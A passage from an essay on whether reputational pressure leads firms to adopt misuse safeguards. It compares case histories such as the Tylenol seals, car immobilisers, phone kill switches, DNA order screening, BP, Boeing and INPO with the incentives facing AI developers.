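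After the 1982 Tylenol poisonings, Johnson & Johnson was worried about its reputation and added a seal to the packaging within ten weeks. It gave up the capsule only after more than three years and another death, and most competitors waited longer. The seal resembles a cheap filter on a chatbot, while the capsule resembles a profitable ability that no filter makes entirely safe.

### Cars that were easy to steal

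Car theft damages a carmaker's reputation less than the poisoning of a medicine damages a drug company's, because the car's owner usually blames the thief, claims on insurance and buys another car. Most cars were easy to break into in 1991, when theft of and from vehicles made up more than 28% of recorded crime in England and Wales.

The British government tried several times to persuade carmakers to build in better security, and failed, according to Gloria Laycock's chapter in Maxfield and Clarke's *Understanding and Preventing Car Theft*. It then tried to embarrass them. In April 1991 the Home Office, the interior ministry, published a Car Theft Index that ranked models by how often thieves took them. *Car Theft in England and Wales* (Houghton, 1992) explains that the researchers divided the number of each model stolen in a year by the average number on the road, so that a model would not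 rank high merely because it was common. This required records of about 70,000 thefts from 16 police forces and a count of the cars in use.

Before the index, every victim knew the make of the stolen car, but no buyer could tell whether that make was worse than another. Laycock thinks the index turned security into a marketing issue. It was still a rough guide to security, since a model's rank also depended on how desirable it was and where its owners parked. Houghton did not expect security to decide the ranking until some cars were much harder to steal than others.

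Vehicle theft in England and Wales began to fall around 1993, about when carmakers started fitting electronic immobilisers, which stop the engine from starting without the right key. The Home Office's *Reducing criminal opportunity* reviews several studies that found cars with these devices are far less likely to be stolen. By 2001, the three models with the highest rates in the theft index were all versions built between 1987 and 1992. Hansard (2003), the record of Parliament, lists one type of Vauxhall Astra at the top, with 117 thefts per 1,000 cars on the road.

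It is uncertain how much of this the index achieved. Burglary rose and fell at almost the same time as car theft, and car theft also fell in countries without a British index. Farrell and Brown (2015) trace improvements in vehicle security to the 1980s, and European Union law made immobilisers compulsory on new cars from 1998. Embarrassment probably led manufacturers to improve security sooner, and the law then completed the change.

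The United States shows what can happen without the second step. American insurers had published theft claims by model for years before the British index appeared, and most manufacturers fitted immobilisers though no law required it. Carrier Management (2024) reports that by the 2011 model year, immobilisers were standard on only 17% of Hyundai and Kia models, compared with 92% of other makers' models. This hardly mattered for years, until thieves worked out how to start the unprotected cars and videos of the method spread on social media. A ranking of past thefts gives buyers little warning of a weakness that thieves haven't yet discovered.

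The same two companies sold cars in Europe, where the law required them to fit the device. Their worldwide reputation was at stake in both places, so concern for it cannot explain the difference, though the legal requirement can.

In February 2023, after owners and the city of Seattle had sued, Hyundai and Kia began offering a free software upgrade. The insurance industry's Highway Loss Data Institute found 53% fewer theft claims for upgraded cars than for eligible cars without the upgrade (HLDI, 2024). A year later it found a difference of 46% (HLDI, 2025). Owners who visit a dealer for the upgrade may also park more carefully, so the software's effect may be a little smaller than these figures suggest. Vandalism claims rose, probably because thieves broke in before they found that the car would not start. ABC News' *Software upgrades for Hyundai, Kia help cut theft rates* reported that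 about 60% of eligible cars had the upgrade by mid-2024, and that theft claims remained high even for those cars. In December 2025 a group of state attorneys general obtained a settlement requiring the companies to offer further repairs and fit immobilisers to all future cars they sell in the United States.

Fitting immobilisers to 92% of models voluntarily was an impressive achievement, but thieves looked for cars without them, so the safeguard protected the public much less than that figure suggests. Someone who wants help with a crime can try different AI models in the same way, and will end up using one from whichever developer has done least to prevent misuse.

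### Phones that a thief cannot use

Thieves stole phones from 3.1 million Americans in 2013, nearly twice as many as the year before. San Francisco's chief prosecutor, George Gascón, and New York's attorney general, Eric Schneiderman, pressed manufacturers to add a "kill switch", a lock that lets the owner disable a stolen phone remotely. Thieves have little reason to take phones they can't sell.

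Apple introduced such a lock in September 2013, before any state required one. Manufacturers had their own reasons to add locks, since the victims were their customers and some thefts were violent. They also had a reason to delay, because people whose phones are stolen usually buy another. Gascón thought the industry had been too slow to act. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Lawmakers call for a smartphone kill switch* reported that he was not satisfied with its voluntary efforts.

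Minnesota passed a kill-switch law in May 2014 and California followed in August, both covering phones made or sold from July 2015. The California bill, which Gascón sponsored, carried fines of up to $2,500 a phone, according to Fortune's *Is a mandatory kill switch the solution to smartphone theft?* (2014). Its more important provision may have been that the lock had to be on when the customer bought the phone (Kopytoff, *Smartphone thieves, meet California's kill switch*, 2014).

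Owners at first had to switch on Apple's lock themselves. A thief can't tell from a distance whether a phone is locked, so each owner who uses the lock makes everyone's phone a slightly worse target. Owners who think only of themselves will overlook this benefit, and many will never open the settings menu. Apple turned the lock on by default in September 2014, weeks after California's governor signed the law. Fortune's *Those kill switches on smartphones are working* (2015) reported that some other manufacturers still left the choice to customers in February 2015. A firm that makes a safeguard optional can advertise its concern for safety while most users remain unprotected.

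Thefts fell quickly. SC Media's *Smartphone thefts decline following introduction of kill switch* gave officials' figures for January 2013 to December 2014.

| | New York | San Francisco |
|---|---|---|
| Robberies of all mobile phones | −16% | −27% |
| Thefts of iPhones | −25% | −40% |

The two rows count slightly different crimes, but iPhone thefts fell more than phone thefts in general, as we would expect if Apple's lock was responsible. eWeek reported that the number of victims nationally fell to 2.1 million in 2014. All these declines came before the state laws took effect. Later declines are harder to interpret because other crime was falling too. MacSurfer noted that larceny of all kinds in San Francisco fell by 8% between 2015 and 2016.

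So a voluntary safeguard accounted for much of the fall in phone theft, though Apple adopted it while prosecutors were campaigning and made it the default once a law was certain. The law's clearest effect was to make slower manufacturers add a lock too. Conditions were also unusually favourable, because the lock cost little, honest customers seldom noticed it, and it protected the people who bought the phones. Few misuse safeguards for AI have all three advantages.

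### The gunmaker whose customers left

Smith & Wesson was the largest handgun maker in the United States when it signed a safety agreement with the federal government and several cities and states. The federal housing department (HUD, 2000) announced it on 17 March 2000. HUD's *Agreement Between Smith & Wesson and the Departments of the Treasury* required the company to supply an external lock with every gun within 60 days and an internal lock within two years. The company also had to add a hidden second serial number that criminals could not file off, and spend 2% of its firearms revenue on developing guns that only an authorised user can fire. Dealers would have to accept new conditions on how they sold and stored guns.

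The company's motive was mainly legal. Cities were suing gunmakers over the cost of gun violence, and the governments that signed the agreement promised to drop their cases in return. By June, 17 local governments had done so and Philadelphia was about to join them, according to HUD's *Cuomo and Street Announce Philadelphia Joins Communities Dropping Lawsuits* (2000).

Gun owners began boycotting Smith & Wesson within days. *NRA Condemns Smith & Wesson Sell-Out* (NRA-ILA, 2000), a statement by the National Rifle Association's lobbying arm, called the agreement an act of "craven self-interest". In *Smith & Wesson bites the bullet* (Associated Press, 2001), a company spokesman said sales had roughly halved. The company laid off about 125 workers in October 2000 and lost its place as the largest handgun maker to Sturm, Ruger. Its owner sold it in 2001, and the new federal administration let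 the agreement lapse. In 2005 Congress shielded gunmakers from most lawsuits over crimes committed with their products, which removed much of the pressure that had produced the agreement.

Nearly every condition for a strong reputational penalty held here. Customers noticed what the firm had done, knew whom to blame, cared a great deal and could buy a similar gun from a competitor. However, they objected to the safeguards rather than the shootings. Gun owners also had an organisation that could tell them all at once which firm to punish, whereas the drivers who avoided honest emissions tests left garages one at a time.

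Gun owners may have disliked locks less than the boycott suggests. A lobbyist for the rifle association attacked the deal as a pact with the Clinton administration, and much of the anger was at a manufacturer for breaking with its industry. Hausman, writing in the gun trade press, noted that the deal affected about 22,000 retailers, who had commercial reasons to object. The changes may also have been smaller than they looked, though Smith & Wesson lost about half its sales over them. The Violence Policy Center, which favours gun control, called the settlement a sham in *Smith & Wesson “Clarification” of Agreement Between Government and Gunmaker*, after the company interpreted several terms narrowly. For instance, the storage rules would apply only to Smith & Wesson's own guns.

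If a rule had bound every gunmaker, angry customers could not have avoided the safeguards by switching to a competitor. Johnson & Johnson could welcome a federal rule because its customers wanted sealed bottles. When a firm's customers resent a safeguard, a rule that also binds its competitors may be the only way for the firm to adopt it and survive. Most AI users have no strong feelings about filters, so a developer that tightens them is unlikely to face a boycott on this scale. The risk is greater for developers that attracted their users by promising few restrictions.

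### Companies that check orders for DNA

Gene-synthesis companies make DNA to order for laboratories that study diseases, develop drugs or breed crops. A customer with bad intentions could order genetic material from a dangerous virus. Many companies therefore screen orders by comparing the requested sequence with those of known threats and checking who the customer is.

Several large DNA synthesis companies formed a consortium in 2009 and agreed on common screening standards. They did this before anyone is known to have used ordered DNA in an attack, so they seem to have foreseen the danger, as Tylenol's maker did not. Their collective reputation gave them a strong reason to screen, since a single attack could have led to severe regulation of the whole young industry. Screening also cost them few sales, because universities and drug companies rarely order anything on the screening lists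 and have their own reasons to prefer a careful supplier. Many of the people in charge were biologists who understood what a pathogen can do. The United States government also issued voluntary guidance in 2010.

The consortium's members have said they account for about 80% of the world market. The rest includes smaller and cheaper suppliers, some in countries with no screening policy. These firms have little incentive to start screening, since an honest customer gets the same DNA either way.

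Joining the consortium did not guarantee that a company's screening worked. In a test described in 2024, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology sent disguised orders for parts of a dangerous virus to 38 companies. Nearly all of them, including members of the consortium, filled the orders. The researchers had told the FBI in advance, and no one was in danger. Customers could not have discovered this weakness by using the service, so only a deliberate test could show whether the screening worked.

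Legislators have begun to move from guidance to law. On 29 January 2026, Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act. *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (Bergeson and Hutton, 2026) explains that the bill would direct the Commerce Department to make screening of orders and customers compulsory. Companies would also face audits and fines of up to $750,000, according to PolicyRisk's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*. The bill was still a proposal in March 2026. Its text (U.S. Senate, *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act*) describes screening as a stopgap until the government has a fuller biosecurity system.

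Some people who want the industry to grow support the proposal. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *CHS commends Senators’ new bill to create federal biotech security framework* (2026) observed that many leading American firms already follow the standards the proposal would impose, and Franz (2026), in *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*, argued that economic and security interests align. If a company already screens, a law mainly raises its competitors' costs.

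This is the closest precedent for AI filters on biological weapons. In both cases, the harm would fall on strangers, the first incident could be a catastrophe, and few honest customers need what the filter blocks. Most of the market voluntarily adopted a safeguard, but some sellers did not, and voluntary adoption did not ensure that the safeguard would stop someone who tried to get around it.

### The cases side by side

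The table compares each case with the six conditions for reputation to produce a working safeguard. Car theft has two rows because its history differed between Britain and the United States.

| | Notice | Attribution | Concern | Exit | Foresight | Substance | What produced the safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tylenol | Yes | Yes | Yes, for buyers' own safety | Yes | No | Good, but capsules stayed risky | Reputation at one firm; law for the rest |
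| British cars | Yes | Better after the index | Yes, among owners | Yes, at the next purchase | Weak | Good | Publicity, then law |
| Hyundai and Kia | Only after thieves learned the trick | Yes | Yes, among owners | Slow | No | Partial | Mostly lawsuits and publicity |
| Phones | Yes | Yes | Yes, among owners | Yes | Partial | Good once on by default | Firms under pressure, then law |
| Smith & Wesson | Yes | Often | Mostly against the safeguards | Yes | No | Disputed | Lawsuits; customers helped undo it |
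| DNA orders | No known attack | Untested | Mainly among scientists and officials | Yes, including to laxer sellers | Yes | Poor in tests | Shared reputation and official guidance |

The victims were mostly the firm's own customers in the first four rows and mostly strangers in the last two. This split matches the share-price studies, but six cases are too few to establish the pattern. The products also differ in price, number of competitors and how easily the maker can prevent the crime, and we can't observe what would have happened in 1982 without the FDA.

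The choice of cases also makes reputation look like a more reliable motive than it is. People remember Tylenol because the brand was famous and recovered. Mitchell studied the poisonings that followed and found significant stock-market losses only in 1986, when the brand was Tylenol again. The other poisoned painkillers were much less prominent. Their makers' managers would have learned that leaving bottles unsealed costs shareholders little, but few business schools teach those cases.

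## Case histories: rare disasters, few competitors and shared blame

Thieves took cars and phones every day, so the makers had many chances to learn, and customers could blame one maker and buy from another. With frontier AI models, by contrast, the worst misuse may happen once in decades, only a handful of firms make the leading models, and the public may blame all of them for a disaster involving one. Each of these circumstances could make reputation fail as a safeguard. The cases below are mostly accidents, so they reveal little about criminals, but they show how firms weighed a huge loss that they thought unlikely.

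### Drivers punish BP, briefly

On 20 April 2010 a well that BP was drilling in the Gulf of Mexico blew out beneath the Deepwater Horizon rig. Eleven workers died, and about 206 million gallons of oil leaked before engineers contained the flow in July.

BP had a good reputation before the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill. From 2000 to 2008 it advertised itself as "Beyond Petroleum", and survey respondents ranked it the greenest of the large oil companies. In *Advertising and Environmental Stewardship*, Barrage, Chyn and Hastings (2014) tested whether drivers punished BP for the spill. They compared BP's filling stations with stations in postal districts that had no BP station, before and after the spill. They had prices from about 5,500 stations, but their sales figures came from a fuel card that employers give to staff, so they may not reflect how families reacted.

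In May, prices at BP stations fell by 2.9 cents a gallon relative to other stations, a drop equal to up to 18% of a typical station's margin. The loss of sales peaked at 7.5% in June. Over the five months until officials declared the well dead, prices were down by an average of 1.1 cents and fuel-card sales by 4.2%. Prices then recovered, but sales stayed low until at least the end of the year.

So people did punish a company for harm to strangers, which the pollution studies of share prices had failed to detect. But the punishment was small. On the five-month figures, a station that normally sells 100,000 gallons a month at the average margin of 16.3 cents a gallon would lose about $1,700 a month, or 11% of its margin. Ten thousand such stations would lose less than $90 million over the five months. BP later put its total bill for the spill at about $65 billion, mostly for cleanup, compensation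 and penalties.

Some of the harm from drivers' boycott of BP also fell on local businesses that had nothing to do with the well, because independent dealers own or lease most American filling stations and sell under an oil company's brand. The prices do not show how much of the loss BP absorbed by charging its dealers less.

After the spill, BP's fuel prices fell less where it had previously advertised more. BP may have chosen to advertise where people already liked it, so Barrage and colleagues looked for differences in advertising that BP had not chosen. Political campaigns crowd out other advertisements, and some cities happened to hold more elections than others between 2000 and 2008. Using only the differences in advertising that elections explained, they estimated that an extra $3.6 million of pre-spill advertising in a city's media market reduced the price drop by 1.44 cents a gallon,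 more than the average drop. They found no such protection for fuel-card sales.

BP's share of stations fell by about 6% after the spill in areas where it had advertised little, as some owners changed brands, but did not detectably fall in areas where it had advertised more. Advertising also seemed to protect BP more in districts with more hybrid cars and other signs of environmental concern, where one might have expected people to feel most betrayed.

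Klein and Leffler argued that spending on a brand gives a firm more to lose by cheating. BP's spending on its brand seems instead to have protected it after the spill, perhaps by persuading drivers that the spill was bad luck. An AI developer that advertises its concern for safety might likewise get the benefit of the doubt after a disaster. If its managers expect that, the advertising will weaken their motive to pay for safeguards that customers can't see.

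### What a clean record teaches

On the day of the Deepwater Horizon blowout, managers from BP and from Transocean, which owned the rig, were on board to celebrate seven years without an injury serious enough to keep anyone off work. According to *Changing Business as Usual* (National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill, 2011), BP's injury and spill rates had also fallen by about 75% since 1999, and its recent safety record in the Gulf was reportedly excellent.

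But those figures measured the wrong risk. An injury rate counts falls, sprains and crushed fingers, which happen often enough to count. *Macondo Well Deepwater Horizon Blowout* (2012), by the National Academy of Engineering and National Research Council, explains that programmes to prevent such injuries do not address most of the causes of large accidents. BP already had evidence of this. In 2005 an explosion at its Texas City refinery killed 15 people and injured more than 170. Investigators found that managers had measured and rewarded personal safety while neglecting worn-out equipment. In 2006 BP's poorly maintained pipes in Alaska leaked more than 200,000 gallons of oil.

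Even a record of large accidents says little about a rare one. If the chance of a disaster is p each year, the chance of n years without one is

(1 − p)ⁿ

| True chance of a disaster each year | Chance of 7 clean years | Chance of 30 clean years | Clean years needed before a firm could reject this risk with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 48% | 4% | About 30 |
| 1 in 100 | 93% | 74% | About 300 |
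| 1 in 1,000 | 99% | 97% | About 3,000 |

If a manager at first thinks an annual disaster risk of 1 in 100 is as likely as one of 1 in 1,000, almost an entire career without a disaster should hardly change that view. The manager should still put the chance of the higher risk at 48% after seven years without a disaster and at 43% after 30.

People seldom reason like this. Each year without a disaster seems to confirm that the precautions were enough, or more than enough, while the savings from cutting one of them appear in the accounts at once. The commission found that BP and its contractors had made a series of decisions that saved time and money without fully appreciating the risks. It also quoted a former BP engineer who had worked on one of the company's North Sea platforms. He said that nobody was ever asked to cut corners, but that the pressure on costs often led to it.

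Near misses are more informative because they are more frequent. In 2003 a gas line on that engineer's platform ruptured and flooded it with methane, which did not explode because the day was windy and nothing made a spark. BP admitted that it had let pipes corrode and paid a fine of $290,000. That was an inexpensive warning, but such warnings help only if managers heed them and staff are willing to report what they see. In a survey of Transocean's crews five weeks before the blowout, 46% felt that some of their colleagues feared reprisals for reporting unsafe conditions.

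A frontier developer can learn even less from its past than an oil company can, because it often replaces its models, and a new model may give a criminal help that the old one could not. Ten years in which nobody used a weaker model to make a biological weapon would be very little evidence that the next model is safe. Figures on common forms of misuse could also mislead managers, as BP's injury rate did. A developer might halve the number of fraudulent accounts each year and conclude that it was getting safer, even though this work did nothing to stop a patient expert from misusing its models.

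Few firms have ever paid more for an accident than BP, whose shares lost about half their value within ten weeks. The penalty was large enough to justify heavy spending on safety, but only if the accident was likely enough. In the yearly test, a loss of $65 billion (L) justifies spending $650 million a year to remove a risk of 1 in 100, but only $6.5 million a year to remove a risk of 1 in 10,000. BP's managers could not have determined from ordinary records which of these risks they faced.

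### Boeing and its only competitor

Boeing and Airbus make nearly all the world's large passenger aircraft. In 2011 American Airlines, which had long bought only from Boeing, ordered 260 planes from Airbus, whose new version of the A320 burned less fuel. Boeing had been considering an entirely new plane, but decided to put larger engines on the 737, a 1960s design, because that would be quicker.

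The 737 MAX's new engines changed how it handled in some steep climbs, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down without pilot input. MCAS relied on a single sensor, although each plane carried two. On 29 October 2018, a faulty reading caused it to force a Lion Air flight into the sea off Indonesia. On 10 March 2019, it brought down an Ethiopian Airlines flight. The two crashes killed 346 people. Regulators around the world grounded the plane, and the US grounding lasted 20 months.

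The table gives the two makers' figures for all their passenger and cargo jets. Net orders are new orders minus cancellations.

| Year | Boeing's net orders | Airbus's net orders | Boeing's deliveries | Airbus's deliveries | Boeing's share of deliveries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 893 | 747 | 806 | 800 | 50% |
| 2019 | 54 | 768 | 380 | 863 | 31% |
| 2020 | −471 | 268 | 157 | 566 | 22% |
| 2023 | 1,314 | 2,094 | 528 | 735 | 42% |

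Much of the decline in Boeing's orders and deliveries had causes other than customers punishing the company. Deliveries collapsed because Boeing could not hand over the 737 MAX while regulators banned it from flying. The pandemic then emptied airports, and long delays allowed many airlines to cancel without penalty. Airbus's net orders rose by only 21 in 2019. Airbus already had about 6,000 unfilled orders for the A320 family and delivered about 640 that year, so an airline that left Boeing would have joined a queue more than nine years long.

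Some customers took advantage of Boeing's weakness but kept buying from it. In June 2019, with the 737 MAX still grounded, the owner of British Airways signed a letter of intent to buy 200 of them, probably at a large discount. By 2025 Boeing was again winning more orders than Airbus, even though a panel had blown out of one of its new planes in flight in January 2024. Because the market had only two firms, Boeing's customers could bargain for lower prices, but most could not do without it.

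Anyone who trusts reputation to keep firms careful can fairly reply that the crashes cost Boeing about $20 billion in compensation, fines and extra production costs, not counting lost orders, and that its chief executive lost his job. The prospect of such a loss should have led even a selfish company to compare the two sensors from the start, as the repaired software now does.

The main reason seems to be that the people who made the decision greatly underestimated the chance of a crash. They assumed that pilots would recognise the fault and correct it within seconds. The design did not change after either of two warnings that the House of Representatives' transportation committee described in a 2020 report. In 2012, one of Boeing's own test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and called the result catastrophic. In 2015, an engineer asked what would happen if the single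 sensor failed.

The cost of caution was much easier to see. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off each plane if Southwest's pilots needed simulator training to fly the MAX, and drawing attention to MCAS might have led regulators to demand that training. A manager who knew that a crash would cost $20 billion but put its probability at 1 in 10,000 would have valued preventing it at $2 million, the rebate on two planes. At a probability of 1 in 10, the value would have been $2 billion.

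The stock market did little to correct this mistake after the first crash. Boeing's shares fell by almost 7% that day, then rose to a record high on 1 March 2019, nine days before the second crash. Investors had apparently decided that Lion Air was to blame, or that the fault would be cheap to fix. The American aviation regulator, which had better information, had estimated in December 2018 that without a repair the fleet might have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, yet it let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on the software.

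Boeing faced the disadvantages of both fierce competition and too little competition. The two aircraft makers competed hard on price and speed before an airline chose between them, which encouraged Boeing to hurry. Once the airline had chosen, it could hardly leave. A small group of AI developers could be in the same position if each fears losing customers over a month's delay, while large customers find it expensive to change models. Most customers could still switch sooner than an airline can, since access to another chatbot doesn't involve a nine-year wait. But aircraft designs also had to be licensed, crashes were publicly investigated, and a regulator could ground every plane. Boeing still neglected a cheap safeguard, even though its customers' own passengers and crews were at risk.

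### Facebook after Cambridge Analytica

In March 2018 newspapers reported that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained data on millions of Facebook users without their knowledge. About 270,000 people had installed a personality quiz, and Facebook's rules at the time let the quiz collect information about their friends too. Facebook later estimated that up to 87 million people were affected. This case resembles misuse more than a crash does, because an outsider exploited an ordinary feature of the product to get data about people who hadn't consented.

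The story made headlines around the world, and many users promised to delete their accounts. Facebook's published figures show little sign that they did.

| | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People using Facebook at least monthly, at year's end | 2.13 billion | 2.32 billion | 2.50 billion |
| The company's revenue for the year | $40.7 billion | $55.8 billion | $70.7 billion |

Facebook's worldwide growth did not hide a lasting loss of users in the countries where people were angriest. The number of daily users in the United States and Canada stayed at about 185 million throughout 2018. In Europe it dipped by 4 million in the middle of the year, when a new privacy law also came into force, but recovered by the end. In a Pew Research Center survey of American users that summer, 42% said they had taken a break of several weeks or more in the past year, and 26% said they had deleted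 the app from their phones. Many evidently came back or used Facebook in another way.

People stayed on Facebook partly because their friends did. Users who left without their friends lost touch with them, and the most obvious alternative, Instagram, also belonged to Facebook. Advertisers, who supplied nearly all the revenue, wanted to reach the people who had stayed. Most users may also not have cared very much, and the figures don't show whether people stayed out of indifference or for lack of alternatives.

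Cambridge Analytica's clients could easily hire other consultants, and the firm closed within seven weeks of the scandal breaking, saying that the coverage had driven away virtually all its customers. The same scandal barely affected sales at Facebook, which customers could not replace.

Investors were nearly as forgiving as users. Facebook's shares fell by 18% in ten days and had recovered by mid-May. They fell by 19% in a single day in July, after the company forecast slower growth and higher costs, including for more safety and security staff. Investors were mainly worried about growth, but a manager could have learned from that year that they object more to lower profits than to a scandal. In 2019 the American consumer regulator fined Facebook $5 billion and imposed new privacy duties, which was a more lasting consequence than anything its users did.

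Facebook had closed the loophole years earlier. It announced in 2014 that it would stop apps from collecting data about users' friends, and it ended the practice for existing apps in 2015, but by then the quiz app had copied the data. Developers of open-weight models have the same problem, because safeguards added to a later release don't affect copies that people have already downloaded.

People can switch chatbots more easily than social networks, because a chatbot works just as well if their friends use a different one. So a frontier developer should have more reason than Facebook to fear losing many users. That reason would weaken if one firm's models were clearly better than everyone else's, or if chatbots came to store years of a person's records.

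### Blame that spreads to competitors

In 2015 American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had fitted its diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. *Firms and Collective Reputation* (Bachmann, Ehrlich and colleagues, 2023) found that the other German carmakers' yearly sales in the United States then fell by 34.6%, and that the amount buyers were willing to pay for one of their cars fell by an average of $2,057.

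An earlier version of the study estimated that BMW, Mercedes-Benz and Smart lost sales of about 105,000 cars worth $5.2 billion, mostly because of damaged reputation. Some buyers avoided diesels of any make, which added to the loss, while others switched from Volkswagens to other German cars, which reduced it. The scandal also made Twitter posts about these makers more negative.

The buyers' suspicion had some basis. In 2020 Daimler, which made Mercedes-Benz and Smart cars, agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle American claims that it too had cheated on diesel emissions tests. But buyers did not know that in 2015, and they seem to have treated a carmaker's nationality as a rough guide to its honesty.

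As the theory of collective reputation predicts, Volkswagen bore only part of the loss it caused. Some AI developers already warn investors about the risk from other developers' incidents. Customers might group developers by country, as they did with carmakers, or distrust all open-weight models because of an incident with one. A careful developer can do little about this alone except try to distinguish itself from the others. Some evidence suggests that this works with investors. *The BP Oil Spill* (Heflin and Wallace, 2017) found that shareholders of other companies drilling in American waters lost less after the spill if those companies had published more about their environmental practices.

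Firms can also try to make their whole industry safer. After disasters in nuclear power and chemicals, American companies in both fields set up bodies to do this, with very different results.

### The nuclear operators' inspectors

In March 1979 part of a reactor core melted at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, and the shares of electricity companies across the country fell. Later that year the industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) on the advice of a presidential panel, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010). *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (Barnett and King, 2008) quotes INPO's first chairman as saying that each licensed company had become "a hostage of each other licensee".

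The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) sends teams of experienced engineers, many of them on loan from other plants, to inspect how a plant is run. By 2011 it was inspecting 104 reactors belonging to 26 companies every 24 months, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Spill panel seeks overhaul of safety culture, regulation*. INPO gives each plant a grade that the public doesn't see. The chief executives of the other companies do see it, at a yearly meeting where the worst performers have to sit among their peers.

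The companies' mutual insurer also considers the grades when it sets premiums. Separately, a 1975 law made every reactor owner liable for a share of the damages from an accident at someone else's plant if those damages exceed the insurance. Because the companies shared the financial liability as well as the blame, each had a direct interest in how well the others ran their plants.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission backs up INPO's oversight with the power to close a plant. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, report that INPO had twice shown the regulator its assessment of a member, and that one of these disclosures led to a shutdown. At Peach Bottom, in Pennsylvania, the regulator itself found operators asleep in the control room and closed the plant in 1987. INPO, which had complained about the plant for years, then told the owner's directors that the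 existing managers could not fix its problems. The company's chairman and president both left soon afterwards.

Reactors became more reliable. By the industry's count, emergency shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to fewer than one a year by 2000. It is hard to know how much INPO contributed, because the regulator also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island and operators already had a reason to avoid shutdowns, since an idle reactor earns nothing. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger point out in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* that almost every firm in a concentrated industry joins such a programme at the same time, which leaves no non-members for comparison. INPO also misses some serious problems. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor's lid, down to a thin inner lining, even though INPO and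 the regulator had visited the plant for years.

INPO's least noticed contribution may be pooling experience. One reactor would have to run for about 300 years without an accident before its owner could rule out a yearly accident risk of 1 in 100. A fleet of 104 similar reactors accumulates that much experience in less than three years, and all the owners can learn from each near miss if they tell one another about it.

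### The chemical industry's promise

In December 1984 gas leaked from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. Most people did not distinguish one company from another, so the industry's trade association created a programme called Responsible Care and required its roughly 180 member firms to join.

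Members accepted ten principles and more than 100 management practices. The rules required them to reduce pollution but set no numerical targets. Each firm assessed its own progress and submitted a report signed by its chief executive. King and Lenox quote a board member who called the association's approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". By 2000 the association had never expelled a member for failing to comply.

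The study compared Responsible Care members with other chemical firms from 1987 to 1996, using emissions that 3,606 plants had to report to the government. It weighted emissions by toxicity, predicted each plant's emissions from its size and products, and treated anything above the prediction as poor performance. Firms with dirtier plants were more likely to be members. After the programme began, members improved more slowly than non-members by one method and no faster by another. Emissions across the industry fell by nearly half, and members' emissions fell too, but Responsible Care did not seem to be the reason.

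This comparison could wrongly blame the programme if firms joined because they were struggling to cut pollution, since they would have improved slowly anyway. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger addressed this by studying the other plants that a firm owned. For example, problems at a plant in New Jersey might lead a company to join the programme, which would then also apply to its plant in Louisiana, where nothing had changed. In data from 1988 to 2001, they still found no reduction in pollution on average. Some of their early estimates showed members' plants releasing 7% to 9% more toxic air pollution for their size than they otherwise would have. Their final estimate, for total toxic pollution, was an increase of about 16%.

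The same two economists found that Responsible Care did reduce accidents in those years, by three a year per 100 plants on one method and by 0.7 on another. The contrast with routine emissions fits what the share-price studies found about customers and strangers. An explosion kills the firm's own workers and wrecks its plant, while most of the harm from routine emissions falls on other people. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2014) also suggests that firms have their own reasons to prevent accidents. It found that the programme's advantage had disappeared in data from 1995 to 2010, perhaps because other firms had caught up.

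Yet Responsible Care seems to have protected the industry's reputation. Barnett and King measured how far an accident at one chemical firm harmed the others. The harm to competitors grew after a major industry crisis and shrank after the programme began. The firms reduced their shared problem of trust without making members' plants cleaner than non-members', which is troubling for anyone who relies on collective reputation.

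| | INPO | Responsible Care in its first decade |
|---|---|---|
| Members | A few dozen similar companies | About 180 varied firms |
| Who checked them | Visiting engineers | The firms themselves, with some review by peers from 1996 |
| What a poor result led to | Embarrassment before other chief executives and dearer insurance | An offer of help |
| Who could force a change | A regulator able to close the plant | Nobody within the programme |

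From 2005, Responsible Care required every member to obtain a certificate from an independent auditor. Li and colleagues found that this had no significant effect on accidents, and *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) found none on emissions. The certificates covered management practices, which a plant can follow while still polluting. The power to impose penalties therefore probably explains more of INPO's success than inspection does, though comparing two programmes in such different industries cannot prove it.

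Frontier developers have some of the advantages that INPO's founders had. There are few of them, they understand their models better than any official does, and a disaster at one could bring restrictions on all. They could share reports of near misses and send experts to test one another's safeguards.

But the electricity companies mostly served separate regions and did not compete for customers, so they lost little by showing one another how they worked, whereas AI developers would be showing their methods to direct competitors. World Nuclear News' *Nuclear power a leader in safety* raises a similar doubt about oil companies, which worry about protecting their methods. It also notes that nuclear operators cannot run without the government's permission. An AI developer that can release a model without a licence could leave a body like INPO as soon as an inspection went badly, and firms that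 never joined would have no obligations to it. The remaining members could publish the failed inspection, but embarrassment would be the only penalty unless a regulator, an insurer or large customers acted on it.

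## AI misuse scandals: what customers, investors and developers did next

The hypothetical photo company blocked fake nude pictures because a scandal would have driven customers away. In the last days of 2025, one of the best-known AI companies let people make huge numbers of such pictures, and its share of users went up.

### Grok's pictures of real people

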